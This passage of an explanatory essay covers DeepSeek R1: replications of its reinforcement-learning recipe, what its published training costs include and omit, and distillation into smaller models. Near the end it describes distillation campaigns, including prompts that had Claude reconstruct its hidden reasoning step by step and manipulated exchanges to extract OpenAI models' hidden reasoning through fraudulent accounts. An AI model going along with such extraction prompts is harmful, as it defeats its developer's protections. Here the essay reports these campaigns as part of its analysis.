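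Hu and colleagues reported doing this in a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 answers, compared with 512 for DeepSeek. Over the whole run, their model wrote nearly 10 million answers, about twice as many as DeepSeek's.

Replication was harder in *DAPO*, where ordinary GRPO on the same 32-billion-parameter base at first reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. The team noted that other groups had also struggled and suspected that DeepSeek's paper left out important details. A series of changes then raised the score to 50%. The largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came from discarding questions on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, since GRPO learns nothing from those.

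The team also loosened the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability, from the usual setting of 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one update, so unusual but useful steps become more common only slowly. The expanded version of DeepSeek's paper gives a setting of 10 for R1's first reinforcement-learning stage and warns that low values hurt performance. This setting may well have been one of the missing details. The team published its code and its 17,000 questions on March 17, eight weeks after R1, so later groups did not have to rediscover the fixes.

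By 2026 the method had also worked on a model larger than DeepSeek's. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 320 Nvidia H200 chips to train two base models from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The table gives their scores after the first stage of training, the closest match to R1-Zero.

| Trained by | Base model | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | 22.3% |
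| DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 47% |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | above 47% |
| *DAPO* team | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 50% |
| Tang and colleagues | Ling-2.5-flash | 104 billion | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek (R1-Zero) | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 77.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | Ling-2.5-1T | 1 trillion | 89.1% |

The scores rise with the size of the base model, although the models also differ in age and training data. Within two months, outsiders could match DeepSeek's result at 32 billion parameters, but they had not matched R1-Zero, which required a much larger base model and the hardware to train it.

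Most early replications also used Qwen2.5. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*SimpleRL-Zoo*, 2025) warned that this family may be unrepresentative because, even before reinforcement learning, its base models follow instructions well and check their own work. They ran the training on ten base models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and found that the models behaved differently from one another during training.

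### Does the training create ability or draw it out?

That warning raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason or gets it to use an ability it already had. The answer affects estimates of how much hidden ability an open base model contains.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for the second view. It uses pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail on a single try, but it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. Pass@k with a high k therefore measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, while k = 1 measures how reliably it does so.

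Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on problems held back from a set of olympiad-level mathematics.

| Model | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a Qwen2.5-7B model that others had trained solved 19, while the base model solved those 19 and four more. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with pictures.

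With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's chains of thought on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge clearly, at least one chain was sound, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes the objection further by counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, the trained models did better than the base models for every value of k. But Yue and colleagues had found the same narrowing in programming, where guessing is much less of a problem because code has to pass a whole set of tests.

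A controlled experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explains much of the conflict. The exact pre-training data of commercial base models is unknown, so they built their own small models and pre-trained them only on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied GRPO and measured pass@128. On problems of the familiar length, reinforcement learning made the models more reliable but did not extend the range of problems they could solve. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, provided that the training questions took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models had mastered. Much easier or much harder training questions did not have this effect.

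The experiment also showed that reinforcement learning needs some exposure during pre-training to build on. When Zhang and colleagues presented the same arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning carried the skill over if at least 1% of the pre-training data had come from that setting, but failed at 0.1%.

This result is unsurprising given GRPO's formula, because a model learns nothing from questions that it always or never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly explains that standard training tends to stay within the base model's range because the model never solves the problems that most need a new approach, and so has no successes on them to learn from. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how a model can get past this limit by becoming reliable at simple steps and then chaining them into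 solutions that the base model could not produce.

Later evidence from ordinary language models suggests that training brings gains and losses at the same time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of other problems as training continued. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that hard problems do the most to expand what a model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget easier ones. A total score can hide both effects. Tang and colleagues reported that their trillion-parameter model first gained new abilities, then went through a long period of refinement.

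Researchers still disagree. In November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* reported that the training changes a model's final choice of words but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest, though. In subjects that pre-training covered well, such as school and competition mathematics, most of the improvement seems to come from making existing ability reliable. The clearest evidence of new ability comes from problems slightly too hard for the base model. The balance between the two in R1 itself is less certain, because the largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of V3's total.

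### The verdict on the hidden surplus

Nesov's central claim in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* was that an open model can have abilities that only later training brings out, and this was correct. DeepSeek had already published V3-Base when it released R1. The base model would have scored poorly on AIME, but the right training could raise its score to 77.9%.

Nesov was also right that human labelling might turn out to be unnecessary. R1-Zero used no human examples of reasoning, only questions with known answers. R1 needed people to rewrite and check a few thousand starter examples and to check some of the material on general tasks. This was a small effort compared with the labelling he thought o1 might have required. He expected better chatbots to take over the labelling, but for mathematics and code, a program that compared answers or ran tests was enough.

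Nesov was wrong about which model would be needed. His scenario centred on Llama 4 and a new level of pre-training scale, but R1 appeared before Llama 4 and used a base model that DeepSeek itself compared with GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The surplus capability was already present in the generation of open models that he had described as apparently helpless.

R1 also doesn't fit the part of the scenario that worried him most, in which a company publishes a model without knowing what others can turn it into. DeepSeek built both V3 and R1, and it had put R1-Lite-Preview online a month before it released V3, so it should have known what reasoning training could add. The work on Qwen2.5-32B is a better match. Alibaba published the base model, and two outside teams raised its AIME score from almost zero to about 50%. Even that was a limited surprise, because Alibaba's own QwQ-32B-Preview had already scored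 50%.

If most of the surplus comes from making existing ability more reliable, testers can detect some of it before a release by sampling many answers to each problem. A tester would have found that Qwen2.5-7B solved about 10% of the olympiad problems when given one attempt at each, and 69% when allowed 256. Repeated sampling is much less useful for dangerous tasks in biology or chemistry, because no program can pick out the one good answer in 256.

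## What the training cost figures cover and leave out

DeepSeek needed little computing time to bring out the ability already in V3-Base, but it did not publish the amount until September 2025, eight months after the release. The figure of about $5.6 million that circulated in January 2025, often rounded up to $6 million, was the cost of one training run for V3. The $294,000 that DeepSeek disclosed in September, with the *Nature* version of its paper, was the cost of the additional reasoning training.

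### The two published figures

DeepSeek calculated both figures by multiplying GPU-hours by $2, the assumed hourly rental price of an Nvidia H800, the version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The numbers for V3 come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and those for the reasoning training come from *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
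|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Data for R1's supervised training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million GPU-hours for all 14.8 trillion tokens. That is about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for eight days and ran the same chips for another 80 hours to make R1. All the reasoning work took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of the total.

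Several news outlets reported the $294,000, which is 5% of the total, as the full cost. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* gave it as the cost of the model. A Reuters story, CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, compared it with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was talking about building a model from scratch, so the comparable figure for DeepSeek is $5.87 million. That makes the gap at least 17-fold, which is still large, rather than at least 340-fold. The story also gave R1's training time as 80 hours, which accounts for only $82,000 of the $294,000.

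Scientific American said in its text that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model, but its subtitle used "$300,000". The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that the figure excluded the cost of V3.

### Whether the figures are believable

In January 2025, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the cost of V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checked this by comparing the arithmetic needed to train a model of V3's size on 14.8 trillion tokens with what 2,048 H800s can do in 55 days. The chips would have had to run at about 23% of their theoretical maximum, an unimpressive rate, so Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas for training costs and got about 2.5 million GPU-hours,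 close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, an American competitor that makes the Claude models, took the figure at face value in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He added that outsiders could verify the model's size but not how much text it was trained on. These checks would therefore not reveal whether DeepSeek trained V3 on more than the reported 14.8 trillion tokens.

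Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the reasoning training before DeepSeek disclosed it. Its estimate of about $1 million was more than three times the disclosed figure. Epoch AI was most uncertain about how many answers the model wrote at each training step. It assumed 65,536, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, but the real number was 512. This made its estimate of the total number of answers written during R1-Zero's training about a hundred times too high. Its cost estimate for that run was only about five times too high, so each answer must have cost DeepSeek roughly 20 times what Epoch AI had assumed. This is partly because the answers were longer, and probably also because chips do far less arithmetic per hour when generating text one token at a time than in pre-training.

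If the September figures are true, R1 used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that DeepSeek had already described in the V3 report, so disclosing the number earlier would not have revealed more chips than DeepSeek had already reported. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had suspected in *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's computing needs because the amount would show that it had more chips than people believed.

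### What DeepSeek left out

The V3 report states that its total covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers change or remove one part of a design to see how much it matters. They may run hundreds of these before the final training run.

The account of R1's costs has similar gaps. To prepare for R1, DeepSeek ran experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, using Nvidia A100s, an older type of chip. It mentioned these experiments but did not count their cost. It also left out the cost of failed attempts on smaller models and of training the six distilled models. DeepSeek trained V3's chat version partly on text from an early model in the R1 series, but the 5,000 GPU-hours listed for V3's post-training are far too few to have produced that model as well. Its cost does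 not appear anywhere unless it was the R1-Zero in the later accounts.

The figures also leave out salaries. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and reported that it was said to offer promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay there at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Even if all 150 people earned $100,000, a year's pay would come to $15 million, about two and a half times the cost of the two training runs combined. Neither set of accounts includes the cost of collecting and cleaning data.

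The figures partly include the cost of the chips, because a rental price has to cover some of what the owner paid for them. But DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, and a company that buys chips must pay the full price before it trains anything on them. Amodei estimated that 50,000 chips of the H800's generation cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would cost about $41 million, seven times the rental cost of the two training runs.

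### Estimates of the whole operation

Patel and colleagues made the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware. They believed the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had many H20s, a weaker model, on order. They put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent over $500 million on chips.

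The published part of the report does not show how SemiAnalysis reached these numbers; for details, it refers readers to a model that the company sells. The total also seems to have changed, since Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* quoted the same report as putting the servers at $1.3 billion. Amodei's figure of 50,000 chips is not independent support, because he took it from the same reporting. He also noted that he could not be certain it was true.

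DeepSeek shared the fleet with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded and financed the company, and the two used it for trading, research and answering users' questions as well as for training V3 and R1. So neither $1.6 billion nor $294,000 is the cost of R1.

The cost of developing the model lies somewhere between these extremes, and data on other companies allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that final training runs made up about 12% of the research computing budget of MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%. These figures exclude MiniMax's video model. OpenAI's share was similar. If DeepSeek's two runs were 12% of its research computing budget, the total would be about $48 million, with a range of roughly $25 million to $92 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because DeepSeek may have divided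 its budget differently and some of its research went into other models. Still, tens of millions of dollars is a much more plausible cost for developing R1 than either headline figure.

### Was the price on trend?

Amodei argued in his essay that V3's training cost was about what anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that costs $40 million to reach today would cost $10 million in a year, $2.5 million in two years and $625,000 in three.

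Amodei compared V3 with Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He estimated that a model of Sonnet's quality should have become three to four times cheaper to train by the time of V3. He also thought V3 was worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to halving the training budget. Multiplying the two factors, he concluded that V3 could cost about eight times less than Sonnet and still be on trend. He thought the real difference was probably smaller, which made DeepSeek "on-trend at best".

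Amodei had a commercial interest in this conclusion and did not publish Sonnet's exact cost. His dates also slightly favor his argument. He assumed a gap of about a year to get the eightfold figure, but elsewhere in the essay he described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. The table shows how much Sonnet would have to have cost for V3's $5.6 million to be exactly on trend, assuming V3 was worse by the amount he suggested. If Sonnet cost more, V3 beat the trend.

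| Yearly fall in cost | Models a year apart | Models eight months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $33 million | $23 million |
| 4-fold | $45 million | $28 million |
| 10-fold | $112 million | $52 million |

If "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost between half and nearly six times what the trend predicted. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, every number in the table halves, which makes DeepSeek look better. Amodei's conclusion is reasonable, but one could also fairly conclude that V3 was modestly ahead of the trend.

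The yearly rate is the weakest part of the calculation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) noted that three sources agree closely: Epoch AI's older estimate that the required computation halves every 8 months, Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and the threefold yearly rate in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Their agreement gives the rate only limited support, because Amodei's figure is a guess and *The Price of Progress* derived its rate from the falling price of running models rather than from training costs.

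In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected the available estimates of how fast better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for training. The central values ran from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. Researchers usually produce these estimates by choosing a level of ability, finding successive models that reached it with less computation, and fitting a line. There are few such models, and companies often do not disclose how much computation they used, so the estimates are very uncertain. Epoch's own best guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between 2-fold and 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrived at a higher estimate by counting only the model that reached each level with the least computation, and by giving some levels more weight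 than others. At either of these faster rates, V3 took more computation to train than expected for its date.

Arguments that DeepSeek did something exceptional usually start by comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier. Llama's largest version took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. Willison pointed out the difference in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* the day after V3's weights appeared. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) added that Llama performed no better than V3, even though Meta had used better chips. It took V3 as evidence that models could keep improving even if companies got no more computing power. If training costs fall by a factor of four each year, five months should cut them by less than half, but V3 took about 90% fewer GPU-hours than Llama.

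But nearly all of the gap comes from V3's design, called a **mixture of experts**, which divides most of the model into small sections and sends each token through a few of them. V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters, which is also about 11 times as many. Other developers had used the technique for years before V3, and DeepSeek had used it in V2, but Meta chose not to use it for Llama 3.1. That makes Llama 3.1 an expensive model for its date and a poor baseline, since a trend in the cheapest way to reach an ability should be based on the most efficient models.

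A comparison with o1 gives more reason to suspect a break in the trend. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI cited a speculative estimate that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. GPT-4o came out about seven months before V3, and a tenfold saving in seven months is equivalent to about 50-fold a year, at the top of Epoch AI's range. If the estimate is right, R1 took unusually little computation to train. But nobody outside OpenAI knows o1's real figure, and the same article warned that many claims about R1's low cost were overstated. The available evidence does not show a break in the trend, mainly because the trend is so uncertain.

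### Adding reasoning and building a base model

For the spread of reasoning models, how the cost divides between pre-training and reasoning training matters more than the total. V3's pre-training took 18 times as many GPU-hours as all the reasoning training. Anyone who downloaded V3-Base could skip the pre-training and, with DeepSeek's recipe and no failed attempts, add the reasoning in about 12 days on 512 rented chips. A start-up or a well-funded university could afford that. Before the figures came out, Amodei wrote that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed.

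Building V3 required much more than the $5.3 million for pre-training. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, and DeepSeek had spent months developing one component of the design, a way to store earlier parts of a text in less memory while the model runs. Another company could rent the same number of chips for 54 days, but it would also need the data, which DeepSeek did not publish, and engineers who could keep the run stable.

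The cost figures support both the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe and Nesov's expectation that others could add reasoning cheaply to an open model, but they do not show that $294,000 was enough to make R1 from scratch.

Figures from other developers of open models show a similar division. Most of the table's figures come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to build their own models. The last column applies DeepSeek's $2 rate throughout for comparison, although some developers used more expensive chips.

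| Model | Work covered | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | Full training | about 6 million | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Full training | 2.788 million | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 120 billion parameters) | Full training | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning only | 258,000 | $0.52 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning training only | 147,000 | $0.29 million |
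| Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B | Adapting Llama to Southeast Asian languages | 76,000 | $0.15 million |

Full training runs cost millions of dollars, and changes to an existing model cost hundreds of thousands. MiniMax's run is the closest to R1's. It also used 512 H800s, for three weeks, and MiniMax reported a cost of $530,000. OpenAI used somewhat fewer GPU-hours to train gpt-oss than DeepSeek used for V3, so V3's price does not look unusual for an open model. These figures also cover only the final runs. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, MiniMax and its Chinese rival Zhipu still used much more computing power on experiments than on final training, so they had to do their own research even though they could read other companies' methods.

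Low costs for followers did not lead the leaders to spend less either. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* presented the $294,000 as a refutation of Amodei's projection that training a single model might one day cost $100 billion, but his projection was about new abilities, and R1's price was for matching an existing one. Amodei's essay predicted that companies would put any savings into better models and raise spending on reinforcement learning from around $1 million to hundreds of millions and then billions. He therefore thought the period in which several companies could produce leading reasoning models would be short. Total spending has risen, as he expected. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

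## Copying the reasoning into smaller models

A developer can make a reasoning model without doing reinforcement learning, by training a smaller model on text written by a larger one. DeepSeek made its six distilled models this way, with far less computation than it used to train R1-Zero and R1.

### How DeepSeek distilled R1

DeepSeek reused the dataset from the third stage of R1's own training. It contains 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, about 395,000 of the examples are mathematics and 211,000 are programming. Another 178,000 cover general tasks such as writing and translation, and science and logic have about 10,000 each.

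The solution to the n⁴ + 289 problem is one of these examples. Distillation works the same way as pre-training. The smaller model (the **student**) receives the problem and predicts the first token of the solution that the larger model (the **teacher**) wrote, then the second, and so on through "Wait, that seems too simplified" to the final 12. After each batch of 64 examples, the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely.

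Anyone who can collect enough of a model's answers, including the chains of thought, can distil it without access to its weights.

DeepSeek trained each student for two to three epochs, or passes through the dataset. It did no reinforcement learning on the students. It thought this could improve them substantially, but left that work to other researchers.

| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
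|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9% | 33.8% | 954 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5% | 49.1% | 1189 |
| Distilled, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 50.4% | 49.0% | 1205 |
| Distilled, 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7% | 59.1% | 1481 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | Qwen2.5 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 1691 |
| Distilled, 70 billion | Llama 3.3 | 70.0% | 65.2% | 1633 |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 |
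| GPT-4o | | 9.3% | 49.9% | 759 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. On GPQA, which also tests knowledge of science, it scored 16 points below GPT-4o and not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. The 70-billion-parameter student did slightly worse than the 32-billion one on AIME and slightly better on GPQA, which makes sense if larger models store more facts.

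### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tried both methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B. Reinforcement learning took more than 10,000 steps, in which the model wrote over 5 million answers, and brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while distillation brought it to 72.6%. Distillation also scored higher on GPQA, by 62.1% to 55.0%, and on the programming test LiveCodeBench, by 57.2% to 40.2%. Better reinforcement learning closes little of the gap, since *DAPO* reports only 50% on AIME with the same base model.

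One likely reason is that distillation gives the student much more information per answer. In reinforcement learning, a 5,000-token answer gets a single score, right or wrong, whereas in distillation the student gets a correction at every token. Distillation can also show the student solutions it would never have found on its own.

Yue and colleagues found evidence that distillation can give a model new abilities. Unlike the models they trained with GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model even when both had many attempts.

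Copying reasoning into smaller models makes it available to groups that could not have produced it themselves. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% on AIME, compared with 22.3% for DeepSeek's best reinforcement-learning run at that size, though the distilled model had the advantage of a newer base model.

The comparison on Qwen2.5-32B leaves out the cost of training R1, the teacher model that produced the examples for the smaller model to copy. DeepSeek called distillation "economical and effective" but thought that going beyond existing abilities might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. That fits the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues described.

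One distilled model has a twentieth of R1's parameters and scores within about 7 points of it on AIME. In the dispute between Kidd and Gwern, this result counts against Kidd's argument based on running costs, and Gwern expected small models of this kind.

### What a copy costs

DeepSeek did not publish the cost of training the students, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two and a half passes through 4.3 billion tokens make about 10.8 billion tokens, so for the 32-billion-parameter student:

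6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (10.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP

An H800 can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, the job takes roughly 1,400 GPU-hours, which costs just under $3,000 at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour. This is a rough estimate, but even at half the assumed speed, the cost would be nearly $6,000, or about 2% of the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for its reasoning training.

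The examples cost about $10,000 according to DeepSeek's accounts, which was more than the training cost. Buying 4.3 billion tokens from DeepSeek's online service at the launch price would have cost about $9,400. But the same dataset can be used to train any number of smaller models, and DeepSeek used it for six.

Two university projects in early 2025 became known for much lower prices. The first, from the NovaSky team at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, appeared before R1. The team's post *Sky-T1* (2025) offered a recipe for an o1-preview-level model "within $450". According to NovaSky's *Sky T1 32B Preview*, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for 19 hours on eight H100s. That is 152 GPU-hours, at about $3 per GPU-hour.

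Sky-T1 performed well, but the description "o1-preview-level" was only partly true. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 and o1-preview scored 40.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview scored much higher, 75.2% to 56.8%.

The $450 covers only the final training run. The blogger btbytes writes in *Sky-T1* that NovaSky generated its examples with Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ and cleaned up some of them with GPT-4o-mini. Alibaba had paid to develop both QwQ and the model that NovaSky trained. The price also leaves out researchers' time, and the companies Lambda Labs and Anyscale provided computing support.

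In the second, even smaller project, described in *s1* (2025), researchers trained the same Qwen model on 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking. The resulting model nearly matched Gemini on AIME 2024. News reports put the computing cost at under $50. Again, that figure excludes the cost of building Gemini and Qwen, and the work of choosing 1,000 good questions.

A thousand worked solutions are too few to teach a model much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the *s1* result as a sign that the reasoning ability was already latent in the pre-trained weights. Nesov had suspected the same of open models in general. More examples may still help, since the *s1* paper left open whether 1,000 could match the results DeepSeek got from 800,000.

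### How well the copies do outside mathematics

Distillation transferred some of R1's abilities better than others. NovaSky measured Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat version of the base model that DeepSeek used, at 16.7% on AIME and 45.5% on GPQA. From there, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model closed about 89% of the gap to R1 on AIME but only about 64% on GPQA. These shares are approximate because DeepSeek and NovaSky ran their tests separately. In programming contests, R1's rating was 338 points higher than the distilled model's, which would make R1 roughly a 7-to-1 favourite.

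DeepSeek reported the student models' scores on only five tests, all in mathematics, programming or science. It did not report how well they recalled obscure facts, wrote or followed instructions, so the evidence about those areas is less direct.

A distilled model that lacks a fact probably cannot make up for it by reasoning longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including distilled versions of R1. The researchers made the distilled models reason longer by adding the word "Wait" up to 12 times when a model was about to stop. Extra reasoning was not yet effective on tasks that depend on knowledge.

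A student model can outscore its teacher, as Sky-T1 did on GPQA with 56.8% to QwQ's 52.5%. But Sky-T1 and QwQ are the same size and come from the same family, so the student probably started with about as much knowledge as its teacher. R1, by contrast, has about 20 times as many parameters as its 32-billion-parameter student.

The White House has also said that foreign developers who distil American models cannot reproduce their full capabilities. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the claim in a policy memo in April 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported. The claim was not a test result, but it agrees with DeepSeek's own scores, in which the distilled models come close to R1 in mathematics and lag further behind in science and contest programming. Those scores give no reason to think that the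 distilled models would match R1 on general knowledge.

### Hidden reasoning as a barrier

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, the most useful part of its output for training other models. Someone trying to distil o1 in late 2024 could collect answers and short summaries, but not the thousands of tokens of reasoning behind them.

Other companies published their models' reasoning chains, so copiers did not need a leak of OpenAI's, as Nesov had thought they might. NovaSky took chains from QwQ, and the *s1* team took them from Gemini. R1 was a stronger teacher than QwQ, and its licence permitted distillation. For a later version, s1.1, the *s1* team replaced Gemini's chains with R1's, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). No company can cut off access to R1, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can generate more examples.

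Hiding the chain of thought still partly protects newer closed models, but people have found ways around it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts in which DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such a reconstruction may differ from the model's original reasoning but can still serve as training text. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

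On September 30, 2026, OpenAI described a similar problem in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said it had stopped an effort, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The operators had manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI blamed Moonshot.

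### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI's models?

In late January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. It did not publish the evidence.

DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. It acknowledged that V3-Base had picked up some OpenAI-generated text from the web. These statements do not cover all of R1's training data. DeepSeek also trained R1 on some general examples reused from V3's chat training, and outsiders cannot inspect them all.

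Other teams' replications show that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning. They repeated the reinforcement learning without a teacher model, and it worked even on a base model older than o1. Copying o1's chains of thought would also have been difficult because they were hidden. DeepSeek could much more easily have used ordinary answers from GPT-4o to improve V3's chat abilities, and the replications cannot rule that out.

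Investigators would need both DeepSeek's training data and OpenAI's access records to settle the question. The access records could show what DeepSeek collected, but not how it used the material.

The American government made a more specific accusation in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, states that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But at least eight of the 12, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, came out after R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates. Some, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the period the advisory gives.

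The list does not include o1. The abilities that DeepSeek supposedly copied include legal work, writing and the use of AI agents, but not mathematics, where R1 was strongest. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but what they published only weakly supports the claim that the January 2025 version of R1 learned its reasoning from American models.

The advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because the figure leaves out data acquired through distillation. Buying that data would have added little to the total. At OpenAI's o1 price of $60 per million output tokens, a dataset the size of R1's would have cost about $260,000, or 5% of the published figure. The much larger omission would be the cost of developing the American models, which customers do not pay in full when they buy access.

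### The disputes of 2026

By 2026 the argument was about newer models and much larger numbers. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month Google also reported an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, a website about law and national security.

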